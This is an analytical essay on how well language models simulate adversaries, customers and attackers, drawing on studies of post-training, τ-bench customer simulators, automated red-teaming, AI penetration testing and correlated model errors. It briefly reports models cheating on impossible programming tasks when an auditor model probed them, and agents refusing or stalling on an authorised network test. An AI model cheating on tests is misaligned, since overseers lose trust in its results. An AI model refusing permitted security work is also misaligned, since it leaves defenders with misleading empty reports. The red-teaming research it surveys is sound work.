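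The results for single traits are not clear-cut. Models lost as many points for playing loyal characters as for playing manipulative ones, even among the moral paragons, although developers don't train assistants to avoid loyalty. The judge was also a language model, so its scores may reflect its own bias about how villains behave.

Models can deceive when a game rewards it, as Claude seems to have done in the simulated nuclear crises. Playing a deceitful character convincingly may be harder than using deceit to win, or the newer models may be better at both.

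### Is post-training the cause?

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, because the traits that models portray worst are ones that developers train them to avoid. They point out that Claude models rank high as assistants but only 10th to 16th as villains. However, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 ranked below every Claude model, and the study included no models from before post-training, so it can't separate safety training from other causes.

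SimBench offers better evidence because Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after post-training. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divided questions post-training lowered scores. For a question with two options, post-training stops helping when people split about 76 to 24.

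They attribute this to what each stage of training rewards. A model trained to predict text is penalized heavily for giving a low probability to something a person really wrote, so it gives unusual answers some probability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the answers that raters like best, and a model can get that reward by giving much the same answer every time. According to their analysis, post-training directly raised the average score by 6.5 points, probably because the models followed instructions better, but lowered it by 1.7 points by making the answers less varied.

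The researchers read the untrained models' probabilities directly but asked the post-trained models to state percentages, which works better for such models. Part of the difference in results may therefore come from the method. A post-trained model's stated percentages may also not match its choices, since it could correctly state that 10% of officers would open fire and still choose the radio warning every time it plays an officer.

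The turning point also does not show that post-training is harmless when a dangerous move is rare, because a model can score well on a question with lopsided answers while leaving that move out, as simulation B did.

Post-training can't be the whole explanation. One of the models that Wang and colleagues tested was trained on conversations with the moralising removed, and its answers were still less varied than people's. The researchers argue that predicting the most likely text favours common views from the start. The two GPT models' answers varied even less, which suggests that post-training makes an existing problem worse. That would also fit the earlier wargame, in which teams of pacifists and sociopaths made much the same choices.

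### Simulated customers

Developers often test AI agents with simulated customers. In τ-bench, a popular test, the agent can change bookings for an airline or orders for a shop. A language model plays the customer, and a program then checks whether the database has the right changes.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. It did worse with four models trained specially to imitate users than it did with people, but the researchers attribute this to the four models' trouble following the task instructions.

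The conversations suggest why the agent had an easier time.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Contain polite phrases | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The human customer answered "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one.

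More capable models did not reliably simulate people more faithfully. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task outcomes and customers' ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, but the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The GPT models were an exception and mostly improved, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1.

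Telling the simulator to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but also far too uncertain. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had some success with a narrower instruction to limit politeness, which brought results closer to those of the groups the simulator had matched worst.

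Seshadri and colleagues also kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed the model that played the customer. This is a rare case in which one model played both roles in some conversations.

| Model playing the customer | Success rate of the GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

GPT-4o's success rate stayed level or rose when another model replaced its own copy as the simulated customer. It should have fallen if sharing a model had been the main reason for inflated results. People didn't attempt this full set of tasks, so the table doesn't show which simulator was the most realistic. It does suggest that many assistants are too cooperative as simulated customers, and that replacing one with another may not fix this.

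### Customers from other countries

For a smaller set of 18 tasks, Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent never completed with a simulated customer to tasks it always completed. The average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design.

With American speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, almost exactly the same as with simulated users. But at a given level of difficulty, the human and simulated success rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points. The simulated rates were too low for some tasks and too high for others, and these errors cancelled out in the overall rate.

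Some of that gap would appear even with a perfect simulator. The researchers sorted tasks by the results of only five simulated runs, so a few tasks ended up in the hardest group by chance and would have gone better on another try. But this affects every group of people, so it doesn't explain why the gap was larger for some than for others.

| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Success rate with people | Average gap from the simulation, in points |
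|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |

The simulator matched young speakers of Standard American English best, as we would expect if its default customer resembles them. But it matched other young Americans only as well as it matched Indians, so nationality is a poor guide to how well a model will portray someone. Each group had only about 40 people, and the differences in success rate between countries were not statistically significant. All the participants spoke good English and were doing an online shopping task. A career general in another country's army probably differs from the model's default much more than any of them did.

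The simulation also gave a misleading picture of why conversations failed. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of failures with simulated customers, but in only 24% of failures with real people. The real customer was at fault in 62%, often because they misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. A developer who studied the simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes and neglect how it handles confused customers. Likewise, a planner might prepare for a rival who understands every signal and overlook one who misreads a routine manoeuvre as an attack.

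### From customers to adversaries

Simulated adversaries probably lack variety too, because the problem appears in surveys, twins and free-text answers, and with many different models. A planner who simulates 100 rival officers should expect them to be more alike than 100 real ones. They will probably also be pulled towards the model's default, since even 500 personal answers didn't overcome that pull.

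The excess cooperation of simulated customers in τ-bench may not carry over to simulated adversaries. A customer wants the agent to succeed, so a helpful assistant playing one only has to exaggerate the cooperation already in the role. A prompt to play an enemy pushes the model away from cooperation, and the models in the nuclear crisis games were far from accommodating.

Foreign leaders also differ from survey respondents in how much information a model has about them. No president will spend two and a half hours answering a researcher's questions, but thousands of articles and speeches may describe what that president has said and done. This could make a famous leader easier to imitate than an anonymous volunteer. But outsiders wrote much of that material, and leaders choose their public words for effect.

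Most people in these studies had no reason to hide anything. A survey respondent may shade an answer to look good, and Peng and colleagues found that twins did worse on questions that tempted people to do this. An adversary hides much more, including its plans, its capabilities and sometimes its goals, so a simulation that perfectly matched its public statements could still be a poor guide to its actions.

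Adversaries can also respond to the simulation's mistakes. If a survey simulation misses an answer that one person in ten gives, it is wrong about a tenth of the population, and the rest don't change their answers because of the mistake. But a rival who discovers that the planner has never prepared for gunboats has a new reason to send them.

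## Simulated attackers compared with recorded attackers

Nobody can check whether a real president would have sent the gunboats that a simulation left out. Realism matters less in computer security, because a simulated attacker that breaks into a system has found a real weakness, whether or not it behaves like any real attacker.

Testers use language models to attack AI systems and computer networks. To test an AI system, they give an attacker model a goal, such as getting an office assistant to send money to a stranger. The target responds to each attempt, and a program or another model judges whether the attempt worked. If it didn't, the attacker revises it and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of tries. In a network test, the attacker model operates a computer, reading the result of each command before choosing the next. It then reports the weaknesses it found for people to check.

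A defender who tests against a simulated attacker is in the planner's position. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failure may mean only that the attacker never tried an attack that would have worked.

### Attackers that share the target's model

*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that changes little besides the model that plays the adversary. The researchers used the same method to train attackers from two families of small models, Qwen and Gemma. The attackers targeted AI agents doing tasks such as banking and booking travel.

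| Attacker | Target | Attacks that fully succeeded | Average progress towards the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 41.8% | 46.6% |
| Qwen | Gemma | 29.3% | 45.2% |
| Gemma | Gemma | 23.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma | Qwen | Not tested | Not tested |

The Qwen attacker did better against the Gemma target than an attacker using the target's own model. The researchers conclude that an attacker's ability matters more than whether it belongs to the target's family. They may be right, but the Qwen attacker could be better against every target, which could hide a disadvantage of sharing a model. The untested pairing would help separate the two effects. The gap is also uncertain, because two of the four test environments had only 14 and 16 cases, and success rates don't show whether the two attackers succeeded in the same cases.

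In another experiment, a model drew more cheating out of a copy of itself than a different model did. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents a situation and tries to draw a particular bad behaviour out of a target model. One such behaviour was cheating on impossible programming tasks, and a panel of other models scored it from 1 to 10. With Grok 4.5 as the auditor, the average score was 4.8 when the target was Grok 4.5 itself and 3.9 when it was DeepSeek V4 Flash. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, both targets scored near the bottom of the scale.

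Sharing the target's session seems to handicap an attack planner more than sharing its model. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeeded in 46.2% of tasks when the target's own session planned them and in 63.2% when a separate session of the same model did. This was partly because the target's session refused more often.

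Defenders who prepare for only one family of attackers can miss more attacks from other families. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, trained a detector on attacks written by two Anthropic models. In their main test, it caught 99.2% of new attacks from the same family, but it caught only 85.5% of attacks by GPT-5.4 mini and 90.0% of attacks by Gemini 3 Flash. The sets of attacks differed in other ways too, so the difference in model family may not explain the whole gap. Still, a defender who tested the detector only against the familiar family would have overestimated how well it worked against the others.

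### When a test finds nothing

When Slater and colleagues gave the auditors in the Petri experiment records of each target's behaviour in a related test, the scores rose for every pairing of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase remained when the auditors were given only a short summary of that test. The targets were the same throughout, so GPT-5.6's low scores without this information reflected the approaches it came up with as an auditor rather than how rarely the targets cheat.

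Additional material could also make an auditor find less. Slater and colleagues gave the auditors a real software project, which other researchers had found makes invented situations more realistic. Grok's two average scores, each from about 20 runs, then fell from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. The project material made no difference when the researchers framed the cheating task another way. Small choices in test setup can therefore affect the scores as much as the target's behaviour does.

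A simulated attacker sometimes finds nothing because it hardly tried. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten professionals look for weaknesses in a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Two of the agents refused the task and a third stalled early, so all three reported nothing, although the network had dozens of weaknesses. A defender who saw only the number of findings could have mistaken a refusal for evidence that the network was secure.

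According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), finding no risks does not mean that the risks are low. A red team's findings depend on its members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds, and whether the model has access to tools.

### People and programs on the same targets

Automated attackers usually succeed more often than people in direct comparisons. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,674 users of a website with 30 challenges to make language models break their rules. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted with some automation and 47.6% of those they attempted by hand.

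That comparison doesn't cleanly separate people from machines, because people chose or wrote the automated attacks and also worked by hand in just over half of the automated cases. Users who know how to automate an attack may be more skilled to begin with. The researchers also identified automation partly by the number of requests, so the automated group includes the most persistent users. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people working by hand were about five times faster when they succeeded.

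*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained specifically to attack other models. The model was tested on scenarios from a 2025 competition for human red-teamers and found working attacks in far more of them than the people had. GPT-5.5, which had no such training, roughly matched the people when given one attempt per scenario. These results show that a model can be a very productive attacker, but a higher total doesn't show that it found everything the people did.

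The results in *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) allow a rough estimate of how often human and model attacks succeed in the same cases. An automated system succeeded in 75% of cases using only attacks devised by people, 78% using only attacks proposed by a model, and 82% or 86% using both (the paper gives both figures). If the combined system succeeded wherever either set of attacks would have worked, both sets would work in 67 to 71% of cases, only the human attacks in 4 to 8%, and only the model's in 7 to 11%. The real overlap could be different because the system also had to choose which attacks to try.

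On the university network, the best agent, a version of a system called ARTEMIS, found nine real weaknesses and outscored nine of the ten professionals. But the ten people together found 49 different weaknesses. Most of them found the same two, and most of the other weaknesses were found by only one or two people each. The agent therefore found at most 18% of what the group found. The two most productive people found 13 weaknesses each, or 27%, so much of the agent's disadvantage came from working alone. Lin and colleagues ran only two versions of ARTEMIS, so we can't tell whether ten copies would have found as varied a set of weaknesses as the ten people did.

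Some differences came from tools. Eight of the ten people found a serious weakness through a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS had trouble using. ARTEMIS reported minor problems with the same software and moved on. Six people found a weakness in one server, but nobody found the same weakness in an older server because their browsers couldn't load its page. Both versions of ARTEMIS found the weakness in the older server because they didn't depend on a browser.

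Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that people had found and it had missed. It found each of them with at least one level of hint, so it could exploit them but hadn't recognised where to look. The models behind ARTEMIS are now old, and Lin and colleagues expected agents to get better at using graphical interfaces, so newer agents may find these particular weaknesses without hints.

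People can also use a model to widen their own search. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), suggestions from an AI agent led individual auditors to try more kinds of attack. But as a group, the auditors covered every attack strategy and type of failure on the researchers' list with or without the suggestions, so the experiment couldn't have detected a gain for the group. The researchers also say that repeated suggestions from one agent could make auditors more alike over time.

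All these comparisons share a limit that *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) calls the "threat-model coverage gap". A threat model is the list of harms, attackers and settings that a test includes. Automation does better than people within a fixed list, but the list may describe a different population from the one that will use the system. The paper compares this with the exclusion of women from clinical trials. Running the same trial more efficiently would not have revealed how a drug affected women. A minimax plan that leaves out the gunboats has the same problem, and a faster attacker doesn't solve it.

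### More success with less variety

Training an attacker to succeed can narrow what it tries. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) sorts the successful attacks from three training runs into seven kinds. The number of successes rose from 541 in the first three rounds of training to 5,616 in the last three. Over the same period, the share belonging to the most common kind rose from 53% to 63%, and in one run it reached 79%. The attacker was also narrow before training, when two kinds made up 95% of its successes, but it had only 20 successes then. A defender who tracked only the total number of successes would have missed the loss of variety during training.

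The most reliable attacker may not be the most varied. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs against one fixed target, in which Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded 85% of the time and GPT-4o mini 56%. But GPT-4o mini took 98 different paths in 100 runs, which makes it the better choice for finding as many ways in as possible, although some of those paths may have differed only slightly.

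### Tests and records of real intrusions

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of what attackers do during intrusions, grouped by the attacker's purpose at each stage. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) applies its categories to published reports of real threats. Staying hidden was the most frequent purpose in the reports. The five most frequent behaviours included encrypting a victim's data and phishing, which deceives people into giving attackers access.

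The university network test underrepresented all three. Its rules barred phishing and destructive actions. The computer staff knew about the test and approved suspicious activity they would normally block, so neither the people nor the agents had much reason to hide. These precautions were sensible on a network in use, but because of them, even a perfect score would be weak evidence about some of the most common parts of a real attack.

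Question-based tests have different gaps. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) covers behaviours that can be tested with detailed questions and graded automatically. It notes that getting in and avoiding detection are harder to ask about without a concrete target. Such tests therefore overrepresent the parts of an attack that have a clear right answer.

Threat reports are also an imperfect standard, because they only describe intrusions that somebody noticed and chose to write up. The attackers who are hardest to detect are probably missing, and a simulation that matched the reports exactly would probably omit them too.

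### When real attackers use the same models

A simulated attacker may be quite accurate if the real attacker has also given the work to a language model. The same is true of a simulated rival president if the real president's staff consult the planner's own model.

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post about attacks carried out with AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September. The attackers combine cheap open models, or illicitly resold access to other models, with software originally made for red teams. So some real attackers are running much the same programs that defenders use to simulate them.

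Today's AI-assisted attackers also behave like the simulated ones. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found the agents work faster than people without such tools, search exhaustively and cost little to run, but are easy to detect. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. ARTEMIS also searched many machines at once, in a test that gave it little reason to avoid detection. Martin also describes incidents from the summer of 2026 in which models from four companies reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means. A test without much stealth may therefore represent today's AI-assisted attackers better than it represents the whole range of attackers in threat reports.

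If the simulated and real attackers run the same model with the same software and instructions, the simulated attacker's probabilities in the earlier convoy calculation, q(m), will be close to the real attacker's, t(m). The attacker's copy will then probably miss the same weaknesses as the defender's copy. But the defender seldom knows which model an attacker has. The NCSC names six of these software frameworks and warns that "different tools come and go". Attackers can switch models if one fails, and a person may notice a weakness that every model missed.

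People also still direct the attacks in important ways. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals, though it is highly likely to increase their speed and scale. Criminals and governments presumably still choose their victims and decide what access is worth having and what to do with it. Martin's account doesn't specify which decisions people made and which they left to the agents. A defender's copy of the model might predict how an agent will search a hospital's network, but not whether a criminal group will attack the hospital or how long it will wait before demanding a ransom.

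Refusals are another difference. An attacker can look for a model that will comply, while a defender may be using an ordinary assistant that declines. In part of the experiment by Slater and colleagues, some requests to GPT-5.6 were blocked as a possible cybersecurity risk. Two copies of the same open model may behave alike, but a defender whose model refuses to attack cannot use it to simulate an attacker.

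## Whether different models make the same mistakes

Another company's model can play the adversary instead of a copy of the planning model. This exposes a wrong assumption in the plan only if the second model doesn't make it too. Researchers have mostly studied shared mistakes with exam questions and forecasts, because they can check the answers, so their results apply only indirectly to simulated adversaries.

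### Wrong answers in common

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, average pair | Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | Extra agreement within one company |
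|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% | 2.2 points |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% | 6.6 points |

The last column adjusts for differences in accuracy and other features. Agreement exceeded chance by nearly 30 points on both leaderboards. Sharing a company accounts for only a small part of that, so switching companies would reduce it only slightly. Sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face.

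Accuracy mattered more on Helm. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than an average pair. A planner who buys the best model from each of two companies may therefore get an unusually similar pair. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

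Among newer models too, errors are only slightly more correlated within a company than between companies. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixed set of questions, the average error correlation was 0.53 for models from the same company and 0.46 for models from different companies. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

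One reason different models make the same mistakes is that they lack the same evidence. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses this mathematically for simple classifiers. If a kind of case makes up a share p of the world, a random sample of n cases has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing none. Suppose one leader in 1,000 would start a war without expecting to win it, as Sadat did. A random sample of 1,000 leaders has a 37% chance of including no such leader, and every model trained on that sample would then lack the evidence. If five companies each independently collected a sample of that size, the chance that all five lacked an example would be only 0.7%. Developers of language models are closer to sharing one sample, because their training data overlap.

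Using a different model is still better than using a second copy of the same one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

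### How many independent sources three models are worth

Spiro (2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now superseded, to estimate the probability of each of 568 events from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it hardly changed when Spiro removed events whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

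A standard formula turns such a correlation into a number of independent sources. Suppose m sources make errors with the same variance, σ², and every pair has error correlation r. The variance of their average error is

σ² × [1 + (m − 1)r] / m.

With k independent sources it would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)r).

Three models with a correlation of r = 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent sources. Adding more models at the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/r, or about 1.3.

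The formula assumes that all the models are equally reliable, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the user averages their answers. It also leaves out any error that is the same on every question, because a correlation measures only how errors vary together. All three of Spiro's models had such an error, overestimating how often events would happen by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

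On the other hand, the correlation of 0.77 overstates how alike the models' reasoning is, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcome. If two forecasters each tossed their own coin to choose between 40% and 60%, their forecasts would be unrelated, but their errors would have a correlation of about 0.96 if half the events happened. Averaging their forecasts would achieve little, as the formula implies, but the reason is that neither knows anything about the future. Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the human figures come from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions, so the true difference could be much smaller.

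Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on questions that didn't depend on the future. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses to a prompt was better, and compared the choices with trusted labels. On 400 pairs, the models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68). On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where the models were less accurate, the correlation was 0.60.

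The table applies the formula to these results. The two-source column matters most for a planner who uses one model to write the plan and another to play the rival.

| Errors compared | r | Two sources count as | Three count as | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates by one small model, repeated | 0.91 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Estimates by different small models | 0.59 | 1.26 | 1.37 | 1.69 |
| Forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.30 |
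| Judgments by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.28 | 1.41 | 1.79 |
| Human forecasts, if r is 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 5.00 |

The tasks differ, so we can't conclude from the table that models became more independent between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6. Only the first two rows are directly comparable.

Hossain and colleagues found far less overlap between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models. The average correlation was 0.07, so one model of each kind together count as nearly 1.9 independent sources. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, and a model can be independent simply by making many mistakes of its own. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent sources from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the majority vote of only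 GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (93.3%).

### Moves that every model misses

When a planner is looking for the rival's possible moves, only one model has to list a move such as the gunboats, provided somebody reads its answer. Averaging the models' answers doesn't suit this purpose. The planner needs to know how often all the models miss the same move, which can't be determined from correlations between pairs of models.

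Suppose the rival has four possible moves, and the planner consults three models, each of which misses two of the moves.

| Rival's move | Missed by, in case 1 | Missed by, in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | Model A | Models A and B |
| Radio warning | Model B | Models A and C |
| Inspection | Model C | Models B and C |
| Gunboats | All three | None |

In both cases, any two models have exactly one missed move in common, and the correlation between their errors is zero, so by the formula the planner has three independent sources. But in case 1 all three models miss the gunboats, while in case 2 at least one model lists each move.

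Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted only 2.3%. With just 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and some of the 17 may have had a faulty answer key. Even so, the result suggests that pairwise correlations understate how often all the models in a large group fail together.

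Chen also points out that if a share β of questions gets a wrong answer from every model, no way of choosing among the models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Coverage is limited in the same way, because the planner won't find the gunboats by comparing transcripts if no model ever produces them.

### Shared habits or hard questions

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) makes the most direct objection to such measurements. It argues that researchers can't say models agree too much without first specifying how much agreement to expect, and that different reasonable expectations lead to opposite conclusions. Nikhil Garg, one of its authors, also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

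The main difficulty is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models answer 100 questions. Eighty are easy, and both models always get them right. On the other 20, each model has a 50% chance of error, independently of the other. Each model will get about 10 questions wrong, and both will be wrong on about 5 of the same questions. The correlation between their errors is 0.44, although neither model influences the other and they share no habits. If all the questions were equally hard, with each model having a 10% chance of error on every one, both would be wrong on only about 1.

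Kim and colleagues partly avoid this by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. But some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so two unrelated models could both choose them. Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a baseline that gives every answer option its own difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases agreement fell slightly below the baseline.

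However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by every model would look like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a good deal in common, the models looked independent. The similarity became visible only when they added other companies' models. They therefore can't tell whether the models on Helm are independent or all so alike that the data can't reveal the similarity. On Hugging Face, which includes many more open models, they conclude that some shared structure remains. The models there fell into two clusters, which matched the models' developers more closely than their strengths.

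Hossain and colleagues also tried to adjust for difficulty, using the small models' errors to measure it. The average correlation between leading models stayed almost the same on the first dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the second. This is weaker support than it seems, because the leading models' errors were only weakly related to the small models' errors to begin with, so the adjustment could hardly have changed much. Mistakes in the trusted labels are another possible cause of the correlation, since three accurate models will all disagree with a wrong label. Random label errors barely affected the results for the small models, but those models made so many mistakes that a few bad labels would make little difference.

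If both models miss the gunboats, switching models hasn't helped the planner, whether the move was hard to foresee or the models learned the same wrong idea about presidents. The cause does matter for what the planner tries next. A human expert on the rival might correct the models' shared idea, but would probably struggle too if the move was hard for anyone to foresee.

Spiro offers a little evidence that people share the models' errors. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters were too optimistic or too pessimistic about much the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. That figure comes from only five subject areas, and the similarity disappeared in questions resolved later.

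### Open-ended answers

Multiple-choice questions limit how much models can differ, but a simulated rival can take any action. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 requests with many acceptable answers, such as writing a motto or a product description. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the lists were. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 71 to 82%, depending on the pair. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

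Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request will always look alike by this measure. They collected pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and the typical pair had a similarity of about 0.7. Between 20 and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the original study's threshold for strong repetition. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither study compared the models with people given the same requests, who might also choose the same subjects, such as rivers.

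Schaeffer and colleagues confirm that the models concentrate on one idea. They collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. The rest included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, but many of the rarer ideas came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors instead of one. If models choose a rival president's moves the way they choose metaphors, a planner who asks 15 models for one move each will mostly get the same move.

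Different models may not make the same mistakes. GPT-5.2 and Claude played the same reckless premier very differently in the simulated nuclear crises, so models that share ideas about time can still differ in how they handle a threat. Using a second model as the adversary could therefore add moves that the planner's own model would never make, but that doesn't mean the second model would predict the real premier correctly.

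### Good forecasts despite shared errors

Leading models now forecast well even though they share many errors. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by only 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to show that either team was better (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasters with people who have outstanding records, reported in 2026 that the best models had likely matched those people.

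Two models can share nearly all their mistakes and still make few of them, because a correlation measures how closely their errors match, not how large the errors are. The forecasting record is good evidence against the idea that language models are generally unable to predict what people and governments will do.

But an average score can hide an error that ruins a plan. In the earlier convoy example, the rival sends gunboats with a probability of 20%, and the planner should avoid the unescorted convoy if the probability is above 10%. A forecaster who says 5% has an expected squared error of 0.1825, compared with 0.16 for one who says 20%. That difference would be hard to notice in a tournament, but a planner who believes the 5% forecast chooses the wrong plan.

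The good record also comes from the best bots, which typically search for evidence and combine several forecasts. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models to forecast events without searching. The squared error of their average forecast was about twice that of a prediction market on the date the newest models' training data ended.

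For a planner who wants a second opinion, some models may be more useful than others. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared models' forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar answers, while Grok 4 differed more. Removing Grok 4 made the best combination of forecasts about 1.7 points worse, but removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made it less than 0.1 points worse. The sample is small, and the researchers give no margins of error. The models also worked from evidence gathered in advance, which may have made their forecasts more alike than if each had done its own research.

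### Asking for a forecast instead of a performance

The planner could also keep the same model but ask it how likely the president is to send gunboats, instead of telling it to play the president.

There is reason to expect a better answer from asking a model for a forecast than from having it play the president. A forecast can express doubt, but a simulated president has to choose one move and may choose the most likely one every time. Zhang's leakage experiment also suggests this, since models often answered questions about a character correctly and then played that character wrongly.

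The drawback is that somebody has to think of the gunboats before asking about them. Tournament questions name the event in advance, so the bots' success shows that they can judge how likely a named event is, but it is little evidence of whether they would have thought of it. A simulated president might produce a move that nobody had listed. The tournament questions also covered different subjects. Aitchison and colleagues' questions included whether Discord would announce plans to sell shares to the public and whether Greenland would set a date for an independence referendum. A president planning to stop a convoy has a stronger reason to mislead forecasters than the people making those decisions.

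Two experiments come close to testing the choice between the methods. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) has a model forecast how a particular person will act in a game of trust, then play that person over several rounds against partners with fixed habits. This checks whether the forecast matches the performance, but the two could match and both be wrong about the real person. The hide-and-seek test in *Beyond Successful Play* checks forecasts against the real opponent. GPT-5.4's forecasts were poor, so asking for a prediction doesn't guarantee a good one, at least when the opponent is an unfamiliar algorithm.

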